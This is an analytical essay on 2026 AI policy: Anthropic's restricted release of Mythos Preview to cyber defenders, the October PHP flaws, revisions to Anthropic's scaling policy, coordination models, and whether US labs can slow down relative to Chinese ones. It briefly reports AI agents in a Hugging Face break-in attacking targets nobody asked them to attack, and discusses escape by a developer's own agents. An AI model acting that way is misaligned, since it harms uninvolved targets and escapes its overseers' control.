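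The study also gives a reason to value the repairs that defenders finished before late August. When those repairs became public, nobody had shown that an open-weight model could turn them into attacks so cheaply. Repairs still pending in September will become public at a time when anyone can use GLM-5.3, so each will help attackers more than it would have in May.

### The October flaws

In the second half of October, researchers and companies disclosed so many serious flaws that security specialists called the month "Black October". The most worrying were two that could let an outsider take control of a web server. Both were in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of the websites whose server language can be identified.

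As far as anyone knows, defenders found these attacks first. Several groups of researchers, all using AI, had built working attacks over the previous few months, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. One group, the company Calif, used OpenAI's models through Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme with aims similar to Glasswing's. Another, Google's security company Wiz, used its own models (Sundararajan, a computer scientist writing in The Indian Express). People had suspected since 2004 that such an attack was possible, but nobody had made one work before. The case therefore tests letting defenders search first, though it doesn't test Mythos Preview itself.

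The defenders nearly kept their lead until the repair was ready. Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the PHP maintainers released the repair on 21 October, and someone also leaked details of the flaws before the release. Nobody, including Amazon, has established how the attacker got the information so early. The researchers' search came just in time if the attacker found the flaws independently, but it gave the attacker the information needed for the attack if the details leaked from the people preparing the repair.

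Attempts then rose into the millions, by Cloudflare's count. Most attempts fail, however, because an attack on these flaws has to be adapted to each target. The security company Hacktron collected what was known about the main October flaws at the end of the month:

| Software | Repair available | Attempted attacks | Confirmed break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP | 21 October | From 17 October | 24 firewalls and one internal server |
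| Brotli, which compresses web data | 21 October | Yes, but one documented attempt failed in all 50 laboratory replays | US authorities list it as exploited, with few public details |
| Plex, a home media server | Early August | From 17 October | Yes, number unknown |
| GitLab, which stores software projects | 21 October | None reported | None reported |

The 24 firewalls were in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and two belonged to an organisation linked to the US government. The researchers who found the break-ins saw signs that the attackers used AI tools, but no direct proof that AI wrote the attack. Wiz had not seen a complete, successful attack on PHP among the systems it monitors. The confirmed damage was therefore small compared with the number of attempts, although such counts leave out intruders who avoid notice.

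Many machines remained vulnerable after a repair was available. The number of vulnerable machines on the internet fell by about two thirds in the first week, but nearly half of the affected organisations still had at least one. By 28 October, the Dutch authorities were tracking 757 products that might contain the PHP flaws, and knew of repairs for 144. The Plex repair had been available for more than two months when the attacks began, but attackers still found outdated servers on which to install cryptocurrency-mining software. A longer head start for Plex's developers would have achieved little unless users installed the update.

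Hacktron also found that the best closed models could adapt the PHP attack to a new target in hours, while the open-weight models it tested failed. So attackers limited to open-weight models still lagged in at least one useful skill nearly seven months after Glasswing began.

### Whether Anthropic withheld anything scarce

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* points out that Anthropic's case for the restriction depends on attackers not already having equivalent tools. Critics doubted from the start that attackers lacked them. The start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. But recognising a flaw once someone has pointed to the right code is much easier than finding it among millions of lines. A paper by Hanzhi Liu and colleagues, described in the Indian Express article, supports the critics better because it reports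 that a coordinated group of open models found ten previously unknown flaws in Chrome.

Results from curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, also suggest that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was modest. The model reported five flaws in curl, but only one was a real vulnerability, and it was minor. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that the model worked better than earlier AI tools. In its review, Epoch found it hard to tell how much of the wider surge in discoveries came from the model and how much from the money Anthropic and OpenAI were suddenly spending on the search.

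Epoch did find a large improvement in building exploits, and even Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who thinks people exaggerated the model's abilities, told Hendrix that it was very good at writing working ones. This partly answers the critics, because attackers need an exploit, whereas defenders can repair a flaw without one. Withholding a model whose main advance is in exploits therefore hinders attackers more than defenders. The same reasoning implies that defenders could have done much of Glasswing's work with models already on sale, if someone had paid for it. The exploits did help defenders in one way. They proved which suspected flaws were real, and this spared maintainers some false alarms.

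Other critics accept that the capability was new but think restrictions are futile or harmful. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that open models had made the debate over access irrelevant. Lawfare had already published a similar argument that keeping such models within a trusted circle for 90 days would achieve less than people hoped. Both are good arguments against relying on restriction for long, but they don't show that the time already gained was worthless. By the exposed-time formula, even a short head start removes some of the danger.

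Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* objects that restricting access concentrates power in a few companies and diverts money from making systems more resilient. Glasswing paid for some of that resilience, so the objection about money applies better to policies that only restrict access. The objection about power is harder to answer, because Anthropic chose who could protect themselves first, and India's government was among those left asking for access.

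### Whether finding flaws too quickly adds danger

Before Glasswing, many of these flaws were dangerous only in principle, because nobody knew about them. Now thousands are on lists that someone might steal or leak, and each repair draws attention to a flaw that many users still have. Anthropic acknowledged in May that the period in which flaws are found quickly but fixed slowly "presents new risks".

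The usual reply is that attackers would find the same flaws anyway. Garrity identified 18 flaws that others had repaired before Anthropic reported them, which is some evidence that separate searchers find the same ones. If outsiders found those without Anthropic's help, attackers may be finding others that Anthropic has confirmed but is holding until maintainers have time for them. That makes holding them risky, but it also weakens the case for not looking for flaws.

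Which effect is larger depends on the flaw. An early report helps even when the repair is slow if attackers would have found the flaw within a few months, but if it would have stayed hidden for another twenty years, finding it helps only once most users have installed the repair. Nobody can tell in advance which kind a flaw is, but as models improve, fewer will stay hidden for long. It therefore makes sense to search first in software whose owners can repair it quickly and update users automatically, and to pay for more maintainers before sending volunteer projects thousands of reports.

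Some defences don't depend on patching flaws. In its May update, Anthropic recommended safer default settings, a second step when logging in, and detailed logs that reveal intruders. Organisations don't need a special model to adopt these, so a head start gives them time whether or not they are on Anthropic's list. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he no longer expects defenders to be able to patch every flaw and that they will have to change their whole approach. If he is right, the number of flaws waiting to be patched matters less than whether an intruder who exploits one can go any further.

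### Would an open release in April have been bearable?

In early October, Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He expected more attacks, but thought they would speed up an existing trend instead of causing a sudden jump in risk. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little seemed to have changed. Some people had predicted much worse, including the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model.

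On 30 October, after that month's disclosures, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent change in how the industry handles software. He also gave more credit to those who had predicted a period of instability. He still distinguished between technology companies having to work very hard and public infrastructure failing, and so far the first description fits better.

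Later events can't fix the weakness in his comparison, which is that GLM-5.3 came out after large companies had spent nearly five months patching thousands of flaws and many organisations had heard warnings. An open release in April would have reached attackers before any of that work. A quiet September therefore fits his view that the danger was never very great, but it fits the view that the head start worked equally well.

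We can't separate the two because we can't observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April. Comparing attacks before and after Glasswing doesn't solve the problem, since GPT-5.5, better open-weight models and far more spending on security all came within the same few months. No one can count the attacks that would have happened without the repairs, and attackers who used a flaw secretly might not appear in the records for years.

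Researchers may be able to make a partial comparison, because the original partners got the model in April and about 150 other organisations got it later. Researchers could check whether similar software suffered fewer successful attacks where its owners had started earlier. The comparison would need care because of how Anthropic chose the first organisations. They are attractive targets, which would make Glasswing look less effective than it was, but they are also unusually good at defending themselves, which would make it look more effective.

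### Why the same approach may do less in biology

AISI's estimate of the lag applies only to hacking, and so does the evidence about what defenders can do with the time. A software company can write a fix in two weeks and copy it to millions of machines at almost no cost. A vaccine has to go through laboratory work, trials and manufacturing before health workers can give it to people one at a time. The first widely used Covid-19 vaccines were authorised about 11 months after the virus's genome was published, which was exceptionally fast, and most of the world's population waited longer to get one.

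Suppose followers catch up after five months in both fields. If defenders need nine months to protect their software, the head start cuts their exposure time by more than half. If they need three years to develop and distribute protection against an engineered disease, it cuts their exposure time by about a seventh. Defenders may also not know which disease to prepare for, whereas a software company can search its own code for flaws.

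Some biological defences are quicker. Companies that make DNA to order can check what customers request, and governments can stock masks and improve the air in public buildings. A lead of several months would help with these, and most of them don't require giving anyone the dangerous model. Holding the model back would then mainly serve to keep it from attackers. That would have to last for years, and whether it could depends on what trailing developers release. Tests by CAISI, part of the American government, found that GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with.

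## Anthropic's scaling policy: whether one developer's rules spread

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview voluntarily, and no rival had to do the same. It had made a much broader promise in September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The policy bound only Anthropic, so much of its value depended on whether other developers would copy it.

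### What Anthropic promised

The policy consisted of "if-then" commitments. If a model gained a dangerous ability, such as helping people with basic scientific training make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to stop until they were.

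The promise affected what Anthropic did. In May 2025, it activated ASL-3, which is mainly about chemical and biological weapons, and built filters that check users' requests and the model's answers. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of the policy, believes Anthropic's models would be easier to trick into helping with such weapons if the policy hadn't forced many busy teams to cooperate. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

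Anthropic's promise to stop always had an exception. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that the first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, had a much broader exception. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then press the US government to act.

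In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the promise to stop.

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Stop, unless the exception applies | No general duty to stop |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Required whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft by hostile states | Expected at higher levels of capability | Recommended for the whole industry |
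| Public reports | Mostly about individual models | Also an overall risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals |

Version 3.0 still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case of its own, Anthropic must match their safeguards before going ahead.

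Neither duty applies if even one careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic has thus made its own duty to delay depend on the least careful of its close rivals, even though the danger from AI may add up across developers.

### The argument for dropping the promise

Anthropic reasoned that overall risk depends on many developers. If one paused to build safeguards and others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

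Despite its wording, this argument is more about who wins a race than about the weakest link. In the earlier race calculation, slowing the careful leaders did net harm only if it cut their combined chance of winning from 90% to below 67.5%. So Anthropic's argument depends on how far a pause would set it back. A pause of a few weeks would make little difference, but one of a few years could leave Anthropic no longer among the leaders.

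Karnofsky expected the old policy to require a pause lasting closer to years. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the models from state-backed thieves by then without pausing or restricting their use so heavily that it amounted to a pause. Anthropic's post announcing the new version (2026) cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the strictest level of security was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

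The thresholds were also harder to judge than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing didn't prove that the risk was high, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended. If crossing a threshold means stopping work, a company with such unclear evidence has a strong incentive to decide that its models haven't crossed it.

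Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would have persuaded anyone. He expected that, in the political climate of early 2026, it would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff. Some companies close behind would have seen it as an opportunity. He thinks a call for restraint is more credible from a company that is winning. He also thinks a safety target works best when it is ambitious but achievable.

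This reasoning is weakest in assuming that Anthropic stays more careful than its rivals while keeping up with them. If the leaders in the race each carry a 1% risk and the followers 3%, it matters who wins. That difference disappears if the leaders can keep their position only by accepting a 3% risk themselves.

### Criticism, and a first test

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have sent a credible warning, whereas a report that finds the risk too high but justifies the release anyway would attract much less attention.

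They came to see the change more favourably after comparing Anthropic's three options. It could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it on paper but use the exception, or drop it openly and publish more about its risks. The second option would tempt Anthropic to claim that it was adding little to the risk from other companies' models. They preferred the third, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

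They still complained that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was binding, and some of them now trusted the company less. They said it could, for example, have committed to minimum spending on its safety goals, which wouldn't have depended on its rivals. They also argued that if the problem needs collective action, then by its own logic Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it had.

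In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi quotes Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, who objects that the company was also the first to write a separate, weaker framework to meet its legal duties. Calvin says the framework contains no binding rules on models used only inside the company. In reply, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed sacrifices the company had made for safety, including supporting California's SB 53 and delaying Mythos.

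Anthropic has kept revising the policy. According to its record of the changes (Anthropic, 2026), version 3.1, from April, clarified that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps the passage about the weakest protections.

It also defines the threshold for automated AI research more precisely. Anthropic crosses the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also crosses it if AI capabilities are advancing, or are about to advance, twice as fast as they would without AI's help, plausibly because of automation. That would mean two years' progress in one, so a combination of computing power and efficiency that normally grows ninefold in a year would have to grow 81-fold.

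On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met this threshold, based on the models it expected to build rather than those it had (Zinner, 2026, in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Five days earlier, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Under the new policy, this kind of public disagreement with a well-informed outsider replaces the promise to stop.

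On 30 November, Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed the early training of its next model by six weeks. Amodei called the delay proactive and said no particular danger had prompted it. So dropping the promise didn't rule out pausing, but the delay was far shorter than Karnofsky had feared under the old rules, and Anthropic can end it when it likes.

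### How much spread to other developers

Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own, and that the principles behind these frameworks later informed laws in California, New York and the EU. By March 2026, Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies with such frameworks and noted that many had used Anthropic's as a model. But governments were pressing for such frameworks at the same time.

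| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its policy |
| Late October 2023 | Leading companies publish safety policies at the British government's request, shortly before its AI summit at Bletchley Park |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its first Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its framework; days later, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promise to publish one |
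| February 2025 | Deadline for the Seoul promise; several more companies publish |

Google DeepMind took eight months, which is longer than "a few" suggests. Its framework came out just before the Seoul summit, and several others came out around the deadline set there. The EU was also negotiating its AI law when OpenAI wrote its framework. Karnofsky and METR had developed the idea in 2023 and promoted it to developers, so it didn't start with Anthropic alone. Some companies may have adopted it for the same reasons as Anthropic, rather than because Anthropic had.

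Anthropic's policy may also have spread partly through the summits. It's easier for a government to ask companies for a document when one of them has already written one, and Karnofsky found that policymakers were much more willing to require what developers already did. Anthropic probably had a large influence on what the frameworks look like and a smaller one on whether companies wrote them.

A policy document is easy to copy, so rivals' adoption of the safeguards themselves is better evidence that the rules spread. Anthropic says that some companies now use filters like its own against biological weapons. Again, it is unclear who influenced whom. OpenAI was running a monitor for dangerous biological requests on its o3 and o4-mini models in April 2025, a month before Anthropic activated ASL-3, though Anthropic had published research on its filters earlier that year.

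The 2026 break-ins are evidence against assuming that safeguards come with the document, since the companies whose agents were involved all had frameworks.

Whether developers behind the leaders adopt the practice matters most for partial coverage. The companies with frameworks at the end of 2025 included Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, but no companies in China. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had signed the promise in Seoul but missed the deadline.

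Z.ai's two-week delay in publishing GLM-5.3's weights is a more hopeful sign, because Anthropic had done something similar with Mythos Preview. But Z.ai may equally have had its own reasons.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how he thinks good practices spread in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

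This plausibly explains how companies competing for the same engineers influence one another, but it gives less reason to expect an effect on a Chinese developer that recruits mostly from a different pool. Amodei's evidence is also his own impression. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that a candidate may praise the practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of how much recruits care about it.

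Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Thezvi thinks this makes the strategy a poor bargain, because Anthropic encourages others to race towards both superintelligence and better safety practices, and its best practices are still inadequate.

A newer case may offer a clearer test of whether one developer's rules spread. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to its employees'. Later that month, several leading companies signed a White House accord that recommended similar steps. The summer's break-ins could explain both the commitment and the accord, so it will be more informative to see which companies still give evaluators access when doing so delays a profitable release.

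### How exceptions can spread

Low standards can spread too. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also stay more protective than the rival.

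OpenAI's clause appeared six months after Anthropic widened its own exception. The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI copied Anthropic, because METR had recommended such exceptions when it first proposed these policies. But a company that borrows the structure of a rival's policy can also borrow its exceptions.

Suppose several developers have such a clause and keep their safeguards at level 8 on a ten-point scale. If a rival releases a comparable system with safeguards at level 3, all of them could drop to just above 3. Each could say that it was still more careful than the rival and that it was adding little to the danger because the rival's system was already available.

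This reasoning is sometimes correct for misuse, but it doesn't work for loss of control. A rival's carelessness doesn't make an escape by OpenAI's own agents less likely or less harmful, and OpenAI's risk adds to the rival's. If OpenAI applies its conditions strictly, it should therefore rarely use the clause to weaken protections against its own agents.

Williams and Freund worried that Anthropic's change would have a similar effect, because other companies could use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding the new reports. Anthropic might then have led other companies to make promises and later to withdraw them.

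### When one careful developer tips the rest

In 2003, the economists Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal published a model of a problem they called *interdependent security*. The model explains when precautions spread without a rule requiring them. In one of their examples, an airline can screen its own passengers' bags but may still receive a bomb in a bag transferred from a careless airline.

In the model, a firm can pay a cost $c$ to remove the chance $p$ that it causes itself a loss $L$. If the other firm doesn't also pay, it has a chance $q$ of causing the first firm the same loss. A firm can suffer the loss only once.

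If the other firm has invested in safety, investing saves an expected $pL$, so it pays when $c < pL$. If the other firm has not, investing helps only if the loss wouldn't have come from the other firm anyway. It then pays only when

$$c < p(1 - q)L.$$

If $p = 0.1$, $q = 0.2$, $L = 100$ and $c = 9$, the limits are 10 and 8. The cost of 9 lies between them, so each firm should invest if the other does and not otherwise. The table gives one firm's expected cost in each case.

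| | Other firm invests | Other firm doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm invests** | 9 | 29 |
| **This firm doesn't** | 10 | 28 |

Two outcomes are stable, both firms being careful and both being careless, because neither firm gains by changing alone. Each loses 9 if both are careful and 28 on average if both are careless. A rule that requires just one firm to be careful changes the other's best choice, because the other now loses 10 if it is careless and 9 if it is careful. Both would then stay careful even if the rule ended.

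With more firms, a firm will pay at most $p(1 - q)^kL$, where $k$ is the number of other firms that are careless. Using the same numbers, that is about 5.1 when three others are careless, 6.4 when two are, 8 when one is and 10 when none are.

Now suppose that four developers face costs of 9, 6, 7 and 9, and all start out careless. A rule that binds only the first makes all four careful. The second joins because its cost of 6 is less than 6.4, then the third because 7 is less than 8, and then the fourth because 9 is less than 10.

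However, partial coverage leads the other developers to be careful only if there is no large gap between one developer's cost and the next. If the third developer's cost were 8.5 instead of 7, neither it nor the fourth would be careful. If the rule then ended, the first developer would stop being careful and the second would follow.

AI developers differ from the firms in this model in two ways that make tipping less likely. One is that, in a commercial race, precautions cost a developer more when its rivals don't take them. If a rival's carelessness raises that cost from 9 to 12, each developer has even more reason to wait for the other to act first.

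The model also includes only the firm's own losses, whereas most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on other people. If a developer expected to bear only half of the loss of 100, it would never pay more than 5 for care. At a cost of 9, it would stay careless even if everyone else were careful, so tipping could not occur.

### Why large groups settle on low standards

People may fail to reach high standards even when everybody would gain from them. John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil tested this in 1990 with groups of 14 to 16 people. In each round, everyone privately chose a number from 1 to 7. Each person then received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number anyone chose, minus 10 cents times their own number.

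Each person earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A person who chose 7 earned only 10 cents if anyone else chose 1. Most people started well above 1, but the lowest number in every group fell to 1 within a few rounds and stayed there. By the tenth round, about seven in ten people were choosing 1.

Group size made a large difference. Most fixed pairs soon settled on 7, because each player could see that the other was cooperating. The researchers also removed the cost of choosing a high number, and almost everyone then chose 7. Choices fell again when the cost returned, so the high choices had not become a habit.

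The number of leading AI developers lies between these group sizes, so the experiments give some hope for coordination if only a few companies need to agree. Roberto Weber found in 2006 that some groups kept choosing high numbers if they started as pairs and slowly grew to 12, with newcomers who knew how the group had behaved. That supports starting with a few developers and adding others gradually.

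Real developers can talk to one another and inspect each other's work, which makes agreement easier than it was for the participants in the 1990 experiment. But unlike those participants, developers gain from beating their rivals. The experiment also applies only to weakest-link risks, not to accidents that each developer might cause separately.

### Giving leading developers a stake in each other's care

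A proposal called *shared residual liability* would change the incentives directly. If a leading AI company caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other leading companies would have to cover some or all of the rest. American nuclear operators already have a similar arrangement. When an accident costs more than the responsible operator's insurance covers, the operators of all the other reactors each contribute up to a fixed amount.

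Suppose four companies can each pay 100 and one of them causes 1,000 in damage. Ordinarily, victims get 100 at most. With shared liability, they get up to 400, and three companies each lose 100 because of another company's mistake. The company at fault still pays first, with everything it has, so sharing the rest doesn't reduce its reason to be careful.

The larger benefit of shared liability would come before any accident, because it would give AI companies a reason to share safety methods, inspect each other and agree on minimum standards. The two careless firms in Kunreuther and Heal's example have a similar reason to cooperate, since each would save 19 if both became careful. Competition law might have to permit this cooperation, and someone would have to check that members didn't use the standards to keep out new competitors.

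The liability would mean little if a disaster destroyed the companies or the courts. It also wouldn't apply to a developer outside the pool. Moonshot, for example, would owe nothing if a member's model caused a disaster, so it would have no new reason to care how members behave. Members would likewise owe nothing for Moonshot's disasters. Lawmakers could make the pool pay for outsiders' disasters too, but members would then be paying for accidents at a company they had no right to inspect and couldn't expel.

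## Slowing American laboratories while Chinese ones continue

American rules and agreements among American companies don't cover Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai. For this reason, even some people who want American companies to slow down think those companies can't slow down much. Anthropic's Dario Amodei took this position in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

Amodei proposed slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, which sped up progress, and because a large group of agents in the Hugging Face break-in had attacked targets that nobody asked them to attack. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent the time on safety research. Under his proposal, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace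 of progress, with governments helping where the law prevented this.

But in a passage Zilan Qian quotes, Amodei wrote that such a slowdown would be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over China, because Chinese projects would overtake them if they slowed down by more than that. He therefore also wanted to widen the lead through chip controls, better protection against theft and measures against distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

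Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he said in his follow-up essay in November that American laboratories were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Slowing down without losing that lead would provide, at best, the lower end of the year or two he hoped for.

The limit also depends on Chinese developers keeping their speed when American ones slow down. In December, an analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk disputed that they would. It put Chinese developers six to seven months behind, and estimated that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't build on American work. If so much of their progress depends on American progress, a slowdown in the United States should slow them too.

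### How far behind Chinese developers are

The first of those figures comes mainly from Epoch AI, which found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. Epoch dates models by their public release, so if a Chinese model released in October matches an American one released in March, the lag is seven months.

Release dates probably understate the American lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic often wait months to release their best models, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. If the American company in that example finished its model in January and the Chinese company released its own as soon as it was ready, the true lag was nine months. The ChinaTalk analysis adds about two months to the lead to account for this, but that figure is a personal estimate.

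The choice of test matters at least as much. Håvard Tveit Ihle, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, found a much longer Chinese lag on tests with secret questions than on public ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. He suspects that Chinese developers train for the public tests, perhaps unintentionally.

Other researchers compare open-weight models with closed ones, which gives a rough idea of how far Chinese models lag because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a Mozilla report that makes this comparison using the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy.

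| Basis of the estimate | American lead |
|---|---|
| Public tests (Tveit Ihle) | 4 to 6 months |
| Length of tasks, open-weight against closed models (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
| Average by release date (Epoch) | About 7 months |
| The same, corrected for unreleased models (ChinaTalk) | About 9 months |
| Secret tests (Tveit Ihle) | 8 to 10 months |

Estimates for hacking alone, such as the UK AI Security Institute's four to seven months, fall within the same range. If Chinese developers kept their pace, a six-month slowdown would erase the American lead under the lowest estimates and leave a few months of it under the highest.

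### What Chinese developers gain by drafting

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, is the best documented way for Chinese laboratories to benefit from American work. American companies now spend more than half of their computing power on reinforcement learning and similar techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* explains that a Chinese company can avoid much of this expense by training on the answers of a model that has already been trained this way. In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Moonshot, one of the companies accused, attributes the improvement in its Kimi K3 model to changes in architecture.

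Followers can benefit from the leaders' work in other ways too. Leading companies pay high prices for new training data and practice environments, which suppliers often sell for much less months later. Followers' researchers read about methods that the leaders have already shown to work, and spies may steal secrets or whole models.

ChinaTalk bases its estimate of what all this is worth on work by the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. The institute's calculation has three steps:

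1. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese ones rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capabilities have grown with computing power, that should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months.
3. Experiments with distillation suggest that it wins back about 6.5 of those months.

Adding the 6.5 months to Epoch's measured lag gives a lag of 13 to 14 months without drafting. The author suspects the true figure is higher, because the institute counted only distillation.

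The second step converts computing power into time. It treats a 16-fold advantage as worth about 13 months, or 3.25 months per doubling. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses a higher rate. It values a tenfold advantage at one to two years, which would make a 16-fold advantage worth 14 to 29 months.

The evidence for the third step is thin. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. But both models were DeepSeek's, and one was far more capable than the other, so we can't infer from this how many months a large Chinese model gains from the answers of a somewhat better American one. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, independently estimated that the gap could almost double without distillation. He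 agrees about the proportion, but he starts from a gap of only three to six months.

Chinese developers might also have made up some of the 13 months through their own efficiency. The ChinaTalk author finds this unconvincing, because laboratories with less computing power can run fewer experiments, and American laboratories can copy Chinese discoveries too. But if Chinese efficiency does explain part of the difference, that part of China's progress would continue when American laboratories slowed down.

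### How much of the lead a slowdown would use up

Suppose that the leaders reach each new capability $S$ months later than they would have, and that followers lose a share $f$ of that delay. This is the relationship used earlier for head starts. If the lead starts at nine months, it becomes

$$9 - S(1 - f) \text{ months,}$$

and the followers reach the capability $fS$ months later than they would have. For a six-month slowdown:

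| Share of the delay that followers lose ($f$) | Remaining lead | Delay to followers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 months | None |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 3 months |
| 1 | 9 months | 6 months |

If $f$ is zero, Amodei's limit is correct, and the leaders lose a nine-month lead by slowing down for nine months. If $f$ is 0.5, they can slow down for 18 months before they lose it, and if $f$ is 1, they never lose it.

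No one has published an estimate of $f$. The 6.5 months is Chinese developers' total gain from distillation, whereas $f$ is the share of an American delay that would also delay them while they could still draft behind American developers. They might stay the same distance behind a slower leader, or they might use the extra time to learn more from the American models already on sale. Finding out would require observing Chinese progress during a long American slowdown, and the pauses of 2026 were too short.

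If ChinaTalk's figures are right, though, they limit how large $f$ can be in a long slowdown. Chinese developers working entirely alone would reach a capability 13 to 14 months after the Americans would have reached it at full speed, and slowing the Americans can't delay the Chinese any further than that. If the Americans took an extra year, they would keep a lead of one or two months at most, and if they took an extra two years, they would be at least 10 months behind. Drafting allows a longer slowdown than Amodei's rule does, but not one lasting several years.

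### Slowing the research or delaying the release

The effect on followers also depends on what the leaders slow down. One option is to limit the computing power they use for research. Each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so giving up a large share of it sets a laboratory back by relatively little time. At 3.25 months per doubling, laboratories that gave up half of their computing power would fall back by a little over three months. ChinaTalk predicts that such limits would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

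*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a lower estimate of the American advantage, nine to one. Parrack argues that the advantage will become more valuable as AI does more of the research, because more computing power will then mean more AI researchers running more experiments at once.

Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while American companies compete. If four American companies shared nine units of computing power equally and one Chinese project had a single unit, each company would have only 2.25 times as much as the Chinese project. At the same exchange rate between computing power and time, that advantage is worth less than four months.

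Another option is to limit the use of AI to improve AI. In November, Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop later ones. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) used a forecasting model to estimate the effect of this rule if it began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement. The estimated delay was about two months for the full automation of AI research and 3.5 to 5 months for the automation of nearly all office work, but these are middle values from very wide ranges.

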